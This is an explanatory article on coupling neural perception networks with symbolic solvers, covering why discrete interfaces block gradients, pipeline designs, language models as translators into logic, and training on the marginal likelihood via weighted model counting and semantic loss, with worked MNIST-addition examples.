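# Connecting neural perception to symbolic solvers: pipelines, end-to-end training and the gradient at the symbolic boundary

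## Neural networks, solvers and the symbols between them

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence joins neural networks, which learn from examples, to programs that reason by explicit rules. In one widespread design, a neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols that record, for example, which digit an image shows or which cell of a maze holds an enemy. A second program, the solver, then applies rules to the symbols to work out an answer. Neural networks cope well with handwriting, blur and noise, for which nobody has managed to write good rules, while solvers are good at arithmetic, logic and search, where the rules exist and one mistake can ruin the result.

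Running a neural network and then passing its output to a solver is easy. Training them together is harder, because a neural network learns from smooth changes in its error, while a solver's answer stays the same for most small changes in its input and then changes abruptly.

### What the network outputs and how it learns

A perception network maps raw input to probabilities over symbols, where a symbol is a discrete value such as "7". For an image of a digit, the last layer of the network produces ten real-valued scores s₀ to s₉, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

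softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the ten values sum to one. A slanted 7 might get 0.85 for "7", 0.12 for "1" and a total of 0.03 for the other eight digits. A system that needs a single symbol takes the most probable one.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which for a single correct symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that symbol. The forward pass computes each layer's output from the previous layer's output, up to the loss. Backpropagation then works back from the loss to the first layer, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule to compute how the loss depends on each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Manhaeve, Dumančić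 and colleagues (2019), who built the neurosymbolic language DeepProbLog, state that this requires every component between the parameters and the loss to be differentiable.

### What a solver takes in and returns

A solver takes a problem written in a formal language and returns an answer that follows from the rules of that language. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, distinguish three tasks: deciding whether a solution exists, finding one (perhaps the best by some measure), and counting them all. In their example, a factory must pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of four and boxes of six. A solver that decides returns "yes", one that finds might return five boxes of each, and one that counts returns 4. Several of the methods for training a network through a solver are based on a version of counting that weights each solution by its probability.

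Four formal languages or problem types come up again and again in this field.

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of assigning true/false values to the variables of a logical formula so that the formula is true. The formula consists of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". A SAT solver either finds values that satisfy every clause or reports that none exist.

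MaxSAT is the problem of finding variable values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. In partial MaxSAT, hard clauses must hold, while soft clauses can be violated for a penalty. This suits perception because firm rules can be encoded as hard clauses and uncertain readings as soft ones.

Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Given a query, Prolog searches backwards through the rules for facts that would prove it. Its terms can be structures such as lists, so a short program can describe objects of any size.

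Datalog is a simpler relative of Prolog that developed in database research. A Datalog program stores its facts in tables and applies its rules until they produce no new facts. Rules may refer to themselves. For example, a path leads from A to C if a path leads from A to B and a single step leads from B to C. Classical Datalog cannot build new structured terms, so it always stops on finite tables.

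### One notation for all the designs

Let x be the raw input, z the symbols and y the final answer. The perception network outputs p(z | x), the probability of each possible set of symbols for that input. The solver is a function S that computes y = S(z). The symbolic boundary is the point where the network's outputs become the solver's inputs.

Usually z has several parts, z₁ to zₙ, one for each image. Most systems run the same network on each image and multiply the results, so p(z | x) is the product of the probabilities p(zᵢ | xᵢ). This product assumes that the parts are independent given the input, which is a design choice. The solver may also only check the symbols, with S(z) equal to 1 if they obey the rules and 0 if they break them. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) allows a more general solver that returns a probability p(y | z). A deterministic solver is the special case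 in which this probability is always 0 or 1.

Training depends heavily on whether S is known beforehand. In DeepProbLog and in *Scallop*'s Datalog-based language (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), a person writes the rules and training only has to find the network's parameters, though DeepProbLog can also fit probabilities attached to the rules. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) starts without rules and has to find them from examples of solved problems. Learning the rules and the network's parameters together is much harder, because the rules are hard to find while the symbols are still noise, and without rules the final answer can't be used to work out which symbols would have been right.

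A system can also use the rules only during training. In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) distinguish a family of methods that put the rules into the training loss and then run the network alone. Such a network may break the rules less often, but no solver checks its predictions, so they are not guaranteed to comply.

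### Pipelines, end-to-end training and weak supervision

In a pipeline, the perception network is trained separately on labelled symbols and then passes discrete symbols to the solver. Training requires labels for z, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of symbols. Wang and colleagues calculated this effect for Sudoku puzzles made of digit images. A network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly will read all of the 36.2 digits in an average puzzle correctly with probability 0.992 to the power 36.2, about 75%, and even a perfect Sudoku solver can do no better if it treats every reading as final. A solver that can change the network's readings can do better, because a misread digit often makes the puzzle inconsistent. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), such a solver repaired 20% of the grids, and the whole system solved 93.3%.

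End-to-end training means training the perception network from the error in the system's final answer. Weak supervision, which Li and colleagues also call algorithmic supervision, means that the training data contain labels for y but not for z. Final answers are often cheap to collect when labels for every intermediate symbol are expensive or impossible to get. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a "danger" detector for a self-driving car, which would need someone to list every dangerous scenario in advance.

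Chang and colleagues warn against treating the two terms as equivalent. A system can be differentiable from end to end and still fail to learn when the labels for the symbols are removed. It can also succeed only because the data already contained those labels. Even when weak supervision produces correct answers, the system may have reached them through wrong symbols that happen to fit.

### Two tasks that recur

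MNIST is a public collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In MNIST addition, x is a pair of these images, z is the pair of digits, and y is their sum, a number from 0 to 18. Training data contain the sum and never the digits. Manhaeve and colleagues trained on up to 30,000 such pairs. Their solver needs a single rule besides the declaration of the network:

`addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.`

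Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows N1, Y shows N2, and Z is N1 plus N2. The labels differ widely in how much they reveal about the digits. A sum of 0 or 18 determines both digits, while a sum of 9 fits ten different pairs.

Visual Sudoku replaces the printed digits of a Sudoku grid with MNIST images. Each of the 81 cells can take nine values, which gives 729 Boolean variables of the form "cell (r, c) holds digit d". Each cell must hold exactly one digit, and each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) states the row, column and box rules equivalently as 810 pairs of cells that must differ. Of the 9⁸¹ (roughly 2 × 10⁷⁷) ways to fill the grid, only 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid.

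"Visual Sudoku" refers to two tasks with different labels. In the version that Seibt and colleagues use, every cell contains an image and the label is one bit, valid or invalid. In the completion version, which Wang and colleagues introduced with 9,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles, some cells are empty and the label is the finished grid, which includes the correct digit for every image in the puzzle. Chang and colleagues found that in the original code these digit labels reached the digit network during training. Later work therefore separates a "grounded" version, where the labels of the image cells are available, from an "ungrounded" one, where they are not. Accuracy on visual Sudoku is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

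### Why anyone couples the two

The simplest reason to connect a neural network to a solver is that solvers do not make reasoning errors on the symbols they receive. Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, gave 200 puzzles as images to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in April 2026. It solved 22.5% when told only whether its proposals were valid, and 36.5% when a MaxSAT solver identified which digits conflicted. The same solver solved every puzzle within seconds, though its task was easier because it received the exact digits instead of images.

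Known rules also reduce the data that a network needs. With 300 training pairs of MNIST addition, DeepProbLog reached 67% accuracy, against 24% for a plain neural network that classified the two images directly into 19 sums, although DeepProbLog's accuracy varied by about 25 points between runs. With 30,000 pairs, the gap shrank to 97% against 93%. Li and colleagues report a more extreme case, a small maze game in which the player must reach a flag and avoid enemies. Their system succeeded in 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while a purely neural system succeeded in 84.9% after 50,000. But programmers had written the path-finding rules into Li and colleagues' system, while the neural system had to learn them from rewards, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of knowing the rules.

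A network that has learned to read digits can be reused for other tasks. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on single-digit sums and used it, without further training, to add two-digit numbers. It got 93.4% right, close to the 95.2% of a system trained directly on two-digit sums. A person can also inspect the symbols, see that the system read a 7 as a 1, and correct it.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) came out of a workshop that the French research agency CNRS supported in October 2026. The paper lists several openings for such systems: small models that need less data and computing power, safety layers that check an agent's actions against a formal specification and can block them, generalisation to unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, and explanations. It gives protein design as an example, because a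 useful protein may have to meet several exact constraints at once and sampling from a neural network often misses some of them. The saving in data is presented as a research hypothesis, and an explanation that traces the solver's steps does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. The writers work on these systems themselves, and they doubt that academic groups can compete with industry for the next big application.

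In industry, by contrast, leading AI models now call solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as tools. A timeline from Lean, a proof checker that verifies mathematics line by line, records that in May 2026 Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, lists Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September. When a language model calls a tool this way, it writes the symbols itself, as program text, and no derivative passes through the tool. Sun and Meel use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, to train language models to write solver programs. Part of the reward depends on whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. The reference formula amounts to a label for z, so their training is not weakly supervised in the sense above.

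### Three yardsticks

Designs for training a network through a solver differ in what they can express, how fast their computation grows and what their numbers mean.

Expressiveness is the range of rules a user can state or the system can learn. A fixed propositional formula, the kind SAT solvers handle, covers a 9×9 Sudoku but needs rewriting for a larger grid. A recursive Datalog rule for paths works on a maze of any size. SATNet can learn rules that nobody wrote down, but its designer limits the number of clauses in advance.

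The amount of computation grows with the number of possible combinations of symbols. MNIST addition has 100 of them, the sum of two four-digit numbers has 10⁸, and Sudoku has 9⁸¹. Clever algorithms avoid listing them all, but only to a limited extent. Dickens and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work that queries in many probabilistic logics are #P-complete or worse, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary SAT formula. A neural network runs in time polynomial in its size, so no network of polynomial size can answer all such queries unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. Any design that stays fast on every problem therefore has to approximate or restrict the rules.

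The meaning of the numbers is the least visible of the three. Marra and colleagues give the example of two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2. If these are the probabilities of independent events, the probability that both occur is 0.14, and any other result is wrong. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, may take the smaller value and return 0.2. This is a valid degree of truth, but a user who reads it as a 20% chance is misled.

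## Why a discrete interface stops the gradient

A small version of MNIST addition shows where training breaks down. Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and a perception network gives these probabilities for two images, A and B:

| | "0" | "1" | "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Image B | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The training label for the two digits is their sum, 3. A pipeline takes the most probable symbol for each image, an operation known as argmax. Here argmax gives 1 for both images, so the solver adds 1 and 1 and outputs 2.

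### A derivative of zero

Gradient descent depends on how the error changes when the network's outputs change slightly. If a little of image B's probability moves from "1" to "2", so that the two are at 0.44 and 0.36, argmax still picks 1, the answer is still 2, and the error is unchanged. Moving more probability has no effect until the two are equal at 0.40. Past that point, argmax picks 2, the answer becomes 3, and the error drops abruptly to zero and stays there.

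Plotted against the network's outputs, the error looks like a staircase. The slope is zero on every step, and at the edge between two steps there is no slope at all. Write p for the probabilities, θ for one of the network's parameters and L for the error in the final answer. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ), where L = error(S(argmax p), y)

Every ∂L/∂pᵢ is zero, so ∂L/∂θ is zero as well, however large the error. Gradient descent therefore leaves the parameters unchanged, and the network makes the same mistake the next time it sees the same input.

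Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) generalize the argument in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* to any solver that takes real numbers and returns whichever of finitely many outputs minimizes an objective. Such a solver's answer must be constant over whole regions of its input and jump at the borders between them. In their example, a small change in road lengths usually leaves the shortest tour through a set of cities unchanged, but occasionally changes it drastically. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that the derivative exists almost everywhere, although solvers are often called non-differentiable. Where it exists, the derivative is zero, so it gives no direction for improvement.

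One could instead make larger changes to one output at a time and run the solver after each to see whether the answer improves. With many outputs this takes too many solver runs, though some methods for estimating a gradient start from a refined version of the idea.

The wrong answer contains information. If the answer is 2 and should be 3, one of the digits is probably a 2, and image B is the more likely candidate because its two highest probabilities are closer together. The derivative contains none of this information. Marra and colleagues stress that training requires only a gradient for the network's parameters, not a differentiable solver. Most remedies rely on this distinction, for instance by training on the probability of the right answer, which changes smoothly with the network's outputs.

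### Losses in both directions

Argmax blocks the error signal on the backward pass and also discards the network's uncertainty on the forward pass. If the two images are treated as independent, the table gives a probability of 0.365 that the sum is 2 and 0.345 that it is 3. These answers are almost equally likely, but the solver receives only "1 and 1", the same symbols it would receive if the network had given each reading a probability of 0.99.

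Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, describe two problems in systems that look at a scene and plan a sequence of actions. Once such a system has committed to a description of the scene, the planner can't correct a perceptual error or account for how uncertain a reading was, and the plan's success or failure doesn't affect what the perception network learns.

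A designer can repair the forward loss alone by giving the solver the probabilities and letting it search for the most probable set of symbols that obeys the rules. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, did this for visual Sudoku. Their constraint solver chooses the digits z that

minimise Σᵢ −log p(zᵢ | xᵢ), subject to the rules of Sudoku

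where the sum runs over the cells that contain images. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum of penalties, which solvers can handle. Overruling a confident reading costs a lot, and overruling a doubtful one costs little.

Any two digits can be added, so the addition rule never contradicts a reading, and the toy example needs another rule to show the effect. Suppose the two digits must also differ. A solver that receives "1 and 1" can only report that no solution exists. A weighted solver compares the pairs of different digits and returns A = 1 and B = 2, which sum to 3. This pair has probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, compared with 0.135 for the reverse.

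In Mulamba and colleagues' tests, the change raised the share of solved puzzles from under 15% to over 92%. Solving took longer, 0.79 seconds per puzzle instead of 0.01, because finding the best solution is harder than finding any solution. The results also depend on how accurate the probabilities are. Neural networks tend to give their top choice too high a probability, which makes it too hard for the solver to overrule a wrong reading. Mulamba and colleagues solved more puzzles after rescaling the probabilities to match observed error rates.

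None of this restores the backward signal. The weighted solver accepts real numbers but still returns one of finitely many answers, so the argument of Vlastelica and colleagues applies to it unchanged. In the toy example, small changes to the table leave "1 and 2" as the best pair, so the derivative stays at zero. Mulamba and colleagues therefore trained their digit network on single labelled images, with no training signal from the Sudoku puzzles.

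### Training the parts separately

Without a training signal from the final answer, the perception network needs its own targets, usually labels for the symbols. Training on these labels is a sound choice where they exist. Chang and colleagues found that SATNet failed completely in eight of ten runs when digit labels reached its digit network only indirectly, through the solver's loss. They judged it better to train the digit network on the labels directly.

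Training the perception model separately treats all its mistakes alike, although the solver's answer may depend heavily on some symbols and hardly at all on others. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* describes the same issue for systems that predict the costs in an optimisation problem. One can train the predictor to get the costs right on average or to produce good decisions, and the two aims can favour different predictors.

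The larger problem is that errors compound. If a network reads each symbol correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it reads all n symbols correctly with probability aⁿ. Wang and colleagues used this formula to arrive at about 75% for Sudoku puzzles with an average of 36.2 given digits. Mulamba and colleagues tested a pipeline that used argmax and an ordinary solver on 3,000 puzzles, and their results were close to the formula's predictions. With a reader that was 94.75% accurate, the pipeline solved 14.67% of puzzles, against a predicted 14.2%. With a 99.384% accurate reader, it solved 80.10%, against a predicted 80.0%. Solving 99% of puzzles this way would require a reader that is about 99.97% accurate, which means misreading one digit in 3,600.

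Most of these errors are visible in Sudoku. With the weaker reader, the solver found no solution for 84.43% of the puzzles, and fewer than 1% ended in a wrong grid that looked valid. In MNIST addition, every pair of digits has a sum, so a misread digit produces a wrong answer without warning. The effect of errors on a pipeline therefore depends on the rules as well as on the perception network.

### The case for pipelines

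A pipeline can use any solver, so the designer can choose the fastest SAT solver or planner available, with its guarantees intact, and replace it later without retraining the network. Faults are also easier to locate. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests language models on legal reasoning, separates translating a legal text into logic from solving the result, so that failures can be traced to one step or the other.

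Perception networks also need fewer symbol labels than before, because a network can learn much of what it needs from unlabelled images and then use a few labels to attach names to what it has learned. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) describes a two-stage system that works this way. Its perception network learns, without labels, to split an image into objects, compress each one and rebuild the picture. It learns to report each object's shape, colour, size and material from a small labelled share of the data. A separate program then learns rules from those reports.

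On a set of 70,000 computer-generated scenes, a network trained with labels for 1% of the images (700) reached 88% accuracy on size and 71% on shape, but only 22% on colour. Colour accuracy rose to 79% with 15% of the labels and 91% with all of them. The number of labels needed also depended on the rule. The rule learner could learn "contains a yellow sphere" from the network trained on 1% of the labels, but it could learn a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube only when the network had 75% of them.

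Tiwari and colleagues then froze the 15% network and connected it to four rule learners. Popper, which searches for logic programs that fit the examples, had a perfect F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.0 on three of five rules. It scored zero on "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", even with flawless symbols. A decision tree scored 0.57 on the first of these two rules, and a Bayesian network scored 0.76 on the second. Tiwari and colleagues claim that the advantage of the two-stage design is that the same perception network can be used with a different reasoner for each kind of rule.

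Their results are less favourable on a medical test, which was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. They trained on one collection and tested on another. With 1% of the labels, their network scored 74.7% on the new collection, against 69.5% for DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on a huge number of images. But DINOv2 scored far higher on the original collection, 81.5% against 65.7%, and it also led on the new collection with 15% or more of the labels.

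The same experiment showed the weakness of separate training. Given correct symbols, two of the rule learners learned "melanoma on the back" almost perfectly. Given predicted symbols, no combination scored above 0.14 at any label share up to 50%. The rule needs both the diagnosis and the body part, and the networks often got the body part wrong. Tiwari and colleagues' own network never got it right even half the time. The pipeline had no way to use the rule's errors to train the networks to recognize the body part.

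### Language models as translators

In the most common pipeline today, a language model replaces the perception network. *Logic-LM* (2023) set the pattern. A language model formulates the problem, a deterministic solver solves it, and a last step puts the answer back into words. The reasoning is guaranteed to follow from the formulation, so it is correct only if the formulation is. *LINC* (2023) paired language models with a theorem prover for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to true/false logic. It reported large gains in nearly every setting, and its mistakes differed greatly from those of a model that reasons step by step in prose.

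Translation remained the weak point. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates programs that fail to run from programs that run but misstate the problem. On a benchmark of analytical questions from the US law school admission test, Logic-LM with the older model GPT-4 produced a program that ran for only 32.6% of the questions, and 60% of those programs gave the right answer. Its overall accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 35.1% when GPT-4 reasoned in prose.

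*Draft-and-Prune* has the model write 20 plans for each question and a program for each plan. The solver runs them all and discards any program that allows no answer or more than one, since each question has exactly one. A vote among the remaining programs decides the answer. Accuracy rose to 78.4%, but without the discarding step it stayed at 45.1%. Sampling many translations recovers some of the uncertainty that a single translation loses, and the solver filters the programs, but neither step trains the language model.

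The benefit shrinks as models get better at reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, the method raised accuracy on the same test from 83.0% to 93.8%. With Kimi-K2.5, accuracy was about the same, at 95.65% for reasoning in prose and 95.43% with the solver.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran the earlier systems on five recent models and found that the benefit also depends on how easily a problem can be put into logic. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial puzzles in regular language, translating the whole problem and running a prover averaged 97.2%, against 87.0% for prose reasoning. On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in natural language, the same approach, in which one faulty clause can spoil an entire translation, got 77.5%, against 80.9% for prose reasoning.

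Their own system averaged 88.4% on FOLIO by limiting the solver's role. The language model proposes a proof step by step, and the prover checks each step separately. The prover can change the final answer only when the model has answered "uncertain", and it then works from the original premises plus the steps that passed. Over all tests, these interventions corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. Most of the remaining wrong interventions arose because the translated premises contradicted one another, and a prover can prove anything from contradictory premises.

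### When the missing gradient matters

Wei and AbdAlmageed directly measured how much the backward signal helps. Their system performs the Blocksworld task, in which it sees pictures of stacked blocks and plans the moves that lead from one arrangement to another. They compared two versions with the same planner. One kept the perception network frozen, while the other let the gradient of the planning objective adjust the network during planning. On 100 clear scenes, both versions solved every problem. On the full benchmark of 600 problems, both solved 596, as many as when the planner received the true arrangement of the blocks. On 100 blurred scenes, the frozen version solved 59 and the adjusted version solved 83 but took about three seconds longer per problem.

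So a missing gradient matters little when the perception network is already accurate on the inputs it will receive and there are few enough symbols that the remaining errors do not accumulate. Clear images of familiar objects often meet these conditions, and pretrained models extend them to more cases. But Marra and colleagues note that a concept may have a slightly different meaning in a pretrained model than in the rules.

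The gradient matters much more when inputs are degraded, when an answer depends on many symbols at once, or when a rule needs a symbol that the network has learned badly. It matters most when there are no labels for the symbols and no pretrained model to supply them. For example, a hard pipeline trained only on the sums in MNIST addition would never learn, because the derivative is zero and the network's parameters would stay at their random initial values.

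## Training on the probability of the right answer

A system for MNIST addition can consider every possible pair of digits, keep the pairs that give the correct sum, and add their probabilities, instead of choosing one digit for each image before the solver runs. The total is the probability that the system assigns to the right answer, and gradient descent can raise it.

### Adding up the assignments that fit

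For an input x with the correct answer y, the probability of the right answer is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with S(z) = y

Statisticians call the probability of the right answer, p(y | x), the marginal likelihood because it sums over the symbols, which the training data do not contain. Training minimises the loss L = −log p(y | x).

In the example with digits 0 to 2, the correct sum is 3 and only two pairs produce it. The pair (1, 2) has probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and (2, 1) has probability 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. The right answer has probability 0.21 + 0.135 = 0.345, so the loss is −ln 0.345 = 1.064. Moving 0.01 of image B's probability from "1" to "2" left the argmax pipeline's answer unchanged, but here it raises the probability of the right answer to 0.348. The solver only determines which pairs' probabilities are added, and the derivative passes through those probabilities.

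Training uses the logarithm of p(y | x) because the gradient of p(y | x) can be too small early on. The derivative of p(y | x) is proportional to p(y | x), which is often tiny when training starts. For example, if a network gives all ten digits equal probability, no sum of two four-digit numbers has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by p(y | x), which cancels this effect.

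### Weighted model counting

Sums of this kind have a long history in logic. A model of a logical formula is an assignment of true/false values that makes the formula true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Weighted model counting gives each literal a weight, multiplies the weights within each model, and adds up the products:

WMC(φ, w) = Σ (over models M of φ) Π (over literals l in M) w(l)

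*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) illustrates this with the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", where a, b and c are true with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and their probabilities add up to 0.475. If every weight were 1, the sum would be 4, the number of satisfying assignments.

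In this scheme, the toy addition has six variables, from "A is 0" to "B is 2". The formula requires exactly one digit per image and either "A is 1 and B is 2" or "A is 2 and B is 1". Each variable has the network's probability as its weight when true and a weight of 1 when false. The formula has two models, and their weighted count is 0.345. *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) describes how to reduce probabilistic inference in general to this kind of counting. The reduction lets a system that trains a network use algorithms designed for counting.

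### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned the weighted count into a training loss for any rule in propositional logic. Their network outputs a probability pᵢ that each Boolean variable is true. The semantic loss of a rule α is, up to a constant factor,

−log Σ (over assignments that satisfy α) Π (variables that are true) pᵢ · Π (variables that are false) (1 − pᵢ)

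This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying the rule when each variable is drawn independently. Xu and colleagues listed the properties such a loss should have and proved that, apart from a constant factor, no other function has them all. For example, a stricter rule can never have a lower loss, and a rule that fixes a single variable must give the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It follows that logically equivalent formulas have the same loss.

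Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on a label, "exactly one class is true", to learn from unlabelled images. For image A in the toy example, with outputs 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of satisfying this rule is 0.028 + 0.378 + 0.108 = 0.514, which gives a loss of 0.67. The outputs already sum to one, but the loss treats them as independent yes/no variables and reaches zero only when one output is 1 and the others are 0. It therefore pushes the network to choose one class confidently, without specifying which.

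With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, this loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from encouraging confidence. When all the images were labelled, the loss made almost no difference.

Results differed for more complicated rules. Xu and colleagues trained a network on labelled paths to mark the edges of the shortest path through a 4×4 grid. Adding a semantic loss for the rule that the edges must form a valid path raised the share of valid outputs from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of entirely correct paths from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual edges fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. About 30% of the outputs still broke the rule, which is possible because semantic loss applies the rule only during training, like the other training-only methods that Dickens and colleagues distinguish.

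### The gradient is prediction minus posterior

The derivative of −log p(y | x) is minus the derivative of p(y | x), divided by p(y | x). The derivative of each term p(z | x) equals p(z | x) times the derivative of its logarithm. For a network parameter θ this gives

∂L/∂θ = −Σ (over z with S(z) = y) [p(z | x) / p(y | x)] · ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is p(z | x, y), the posterior probability of the symbols z once the correct answer is known. The gradient is therefore an average over all the assignments that fit the answer, weighted by this probability.

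The formula becomes simpler when a softmax produces the probabilities and the network treats each image independently. Let sᵢₖ be the score for symbol k in image i. Raising this score changes log p(zᵢ = j | xᵢ) at a rate of 1 − p(zᵢ = k | xᵢ) if j is k, and at a rate of −p(zᵢ = k | xᵢ) otherwise. Averaging over the posterior gives

∂L/∂sᵢₖ = p(zᵢ = k | xᵢ) − p(zᵢ = k | x, y)

The gradient on a score is the network's prediction minus the posterior. If the training data labelled the digit, the posterior would be 1 for that digit and 0 for the rest, and this would be the usual cross-entropy gradient. So training on final answers works like training on labelled symbols, except that the label is probabilistic and comes from the rules and the network's own predictions. Seibt and colleagues prove the general equivalence, and some systems use the posterior directly as a label.

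In the toy example, the posterior for (1, 2) is 0.21 / 0.345 = 0.609, and for (2, 1) it is 0.135 / 0.345 = 0.391. This gives the following gradients:

| Image | Symbol | Prediction | Posterior | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "0" | 0.100 | 0 | +0.100 |
| A | "1" | 0.600 | 0.609 | −0.009 |
| A | "2" | 0.300 | 0.391 | −0.091 |
| B | "0" | 0.200 | 0 | +0.200 |
| B | "1" | 0.450 | 0.391 | +0.059 |
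| B | "2" | 0.350 | 0.609 | −0.259 |

Gradient descent lowers scores that have a positive gradient and raises those that have a negative one. Both scores for "0" fall, because no pair containing a 0 adds up to 3. The largest change raises the score for "2" in image B, the image that argmax got wrong. The score for "1" in image B falls, because a 1 there fits the answer only if image A shows a 2, and the network gives that a lower probability than a 1.

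Suppose we apply a step of size 1 directly to the scores. Image B's probabilities become about 0.157, 0.407 and 0.435, so its most probable digit is now 2. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.345 to 0.388, and the loss falls to 0.947. In real training, the step changes the network's parameters, which also changes the scores of many other images.

The update for image A is less helpful. If the true digits are 1 and 2, its score for "1" should rise the most, but its score for "2" rises about ten times as much as its score for "1". The probability of "1" falls from 0.600 to 0.591 after the step. This happens because image B's preference for "1" supports the pair (2, 1), which the answer alone cannot rule out. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) therefore distinguishes possible assignments from correct ones. For example, 4 and 9 add up to 13, but so do other pairs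 that the images might show.

### An older link between derivatives and posteriors

The connection between differentiation and probabilistic reasoning is older than its use in training networks on answers. *A differential approach to inference in Bayesian networks* (Darwiche, 2003) represents a Bayesian network, a probability model that records which variables depend directly on which others, as a polynomial with an indicator for each value of each variable. If each indicator is set to 0 when its value contradicts the evidence and to 1 otherwise, the polynomial equals the probability of the evidence. For any variable outside the evidence, dividing the polynomial's derivative with respect to one of its indicators by that probability gives the posterior probability of the corresponding value.

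A small example in Darwiche's work has two true/false variables, A and B. The probability that both are true is 0.03, and the probability that A is true and B is false is 0.27. If the evidence is that A is true, the polynomial equals 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. Its derivative with respect to the indicator for "B is true" is 0.03, so the posterior probability that B is true is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1.

*A Differential Semantics for Jointree Algorithms*, by Park and Darwiche, gives a version for the probabilities stored in the network. Multiply the stored probability by the derivative of the evidence's probability with respect to it, then divide by the probability of the evidence. In the addition example, the probability of the evidence is 0.345, and its derivative with respect to the probability that B is "2" is 0.6, the probability that A is "1". The result is 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.345 = 0.609, which matches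 the posterior in the table. The paper also proves that jointree algorithms, a standard exact method for Bayesian networks, perform this differentiation implicitly. One backward pass gives the posteriors of all the variables, much as backpropagation gives the derivatives for all of a neural network's parameters.

Maene and De Raedt (2025) state the same principle for weighted model counting in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*: the derivative with respect to a literal's weight is the weighted count of the formula with that literal fixed as true. Maene and colleagues show that when a variable's two weights must sum to one, the derivative is the count with the variable true minus the count with it false. In their three-variable example, the count is 0.925 if a is true and 0.025 if a is false, so the derivative is 0.9.

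### When the label carries little information

The posterior can differ from the prediction only if the answer rules out some symbols or makes them less likely. Suppose an untrained network gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1 for both images. The gradients on each image's scores then depend only on the label:

| Sum | Pairs that fit | Gradient on each image's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.9 for "0", +0.1 for the others |
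| 1 | 2 | −0.4 for "0" and "1", +0.1 for the others |
| 5 | 6 | −0.067 for "0" to "5", +0.1 for "6" to "9" |
| 8 | 9 | −0.011 for "0" to "8", +0.1 for "9" |
| 9 | 10 | 0 for every digit |

A sum of 0 gives the same gradient as labeling both digits. When the network predicts a uniform distribution for each digit, a sum of 9 gives exactly zero gradient. Each digit appears once in each position among the ten pairs that add up to 9, so the posterior for each digit is also uniform. The loss is still 2.30, far from its minimum. A sum of 9 is also the most common when digits are evenly distributed.

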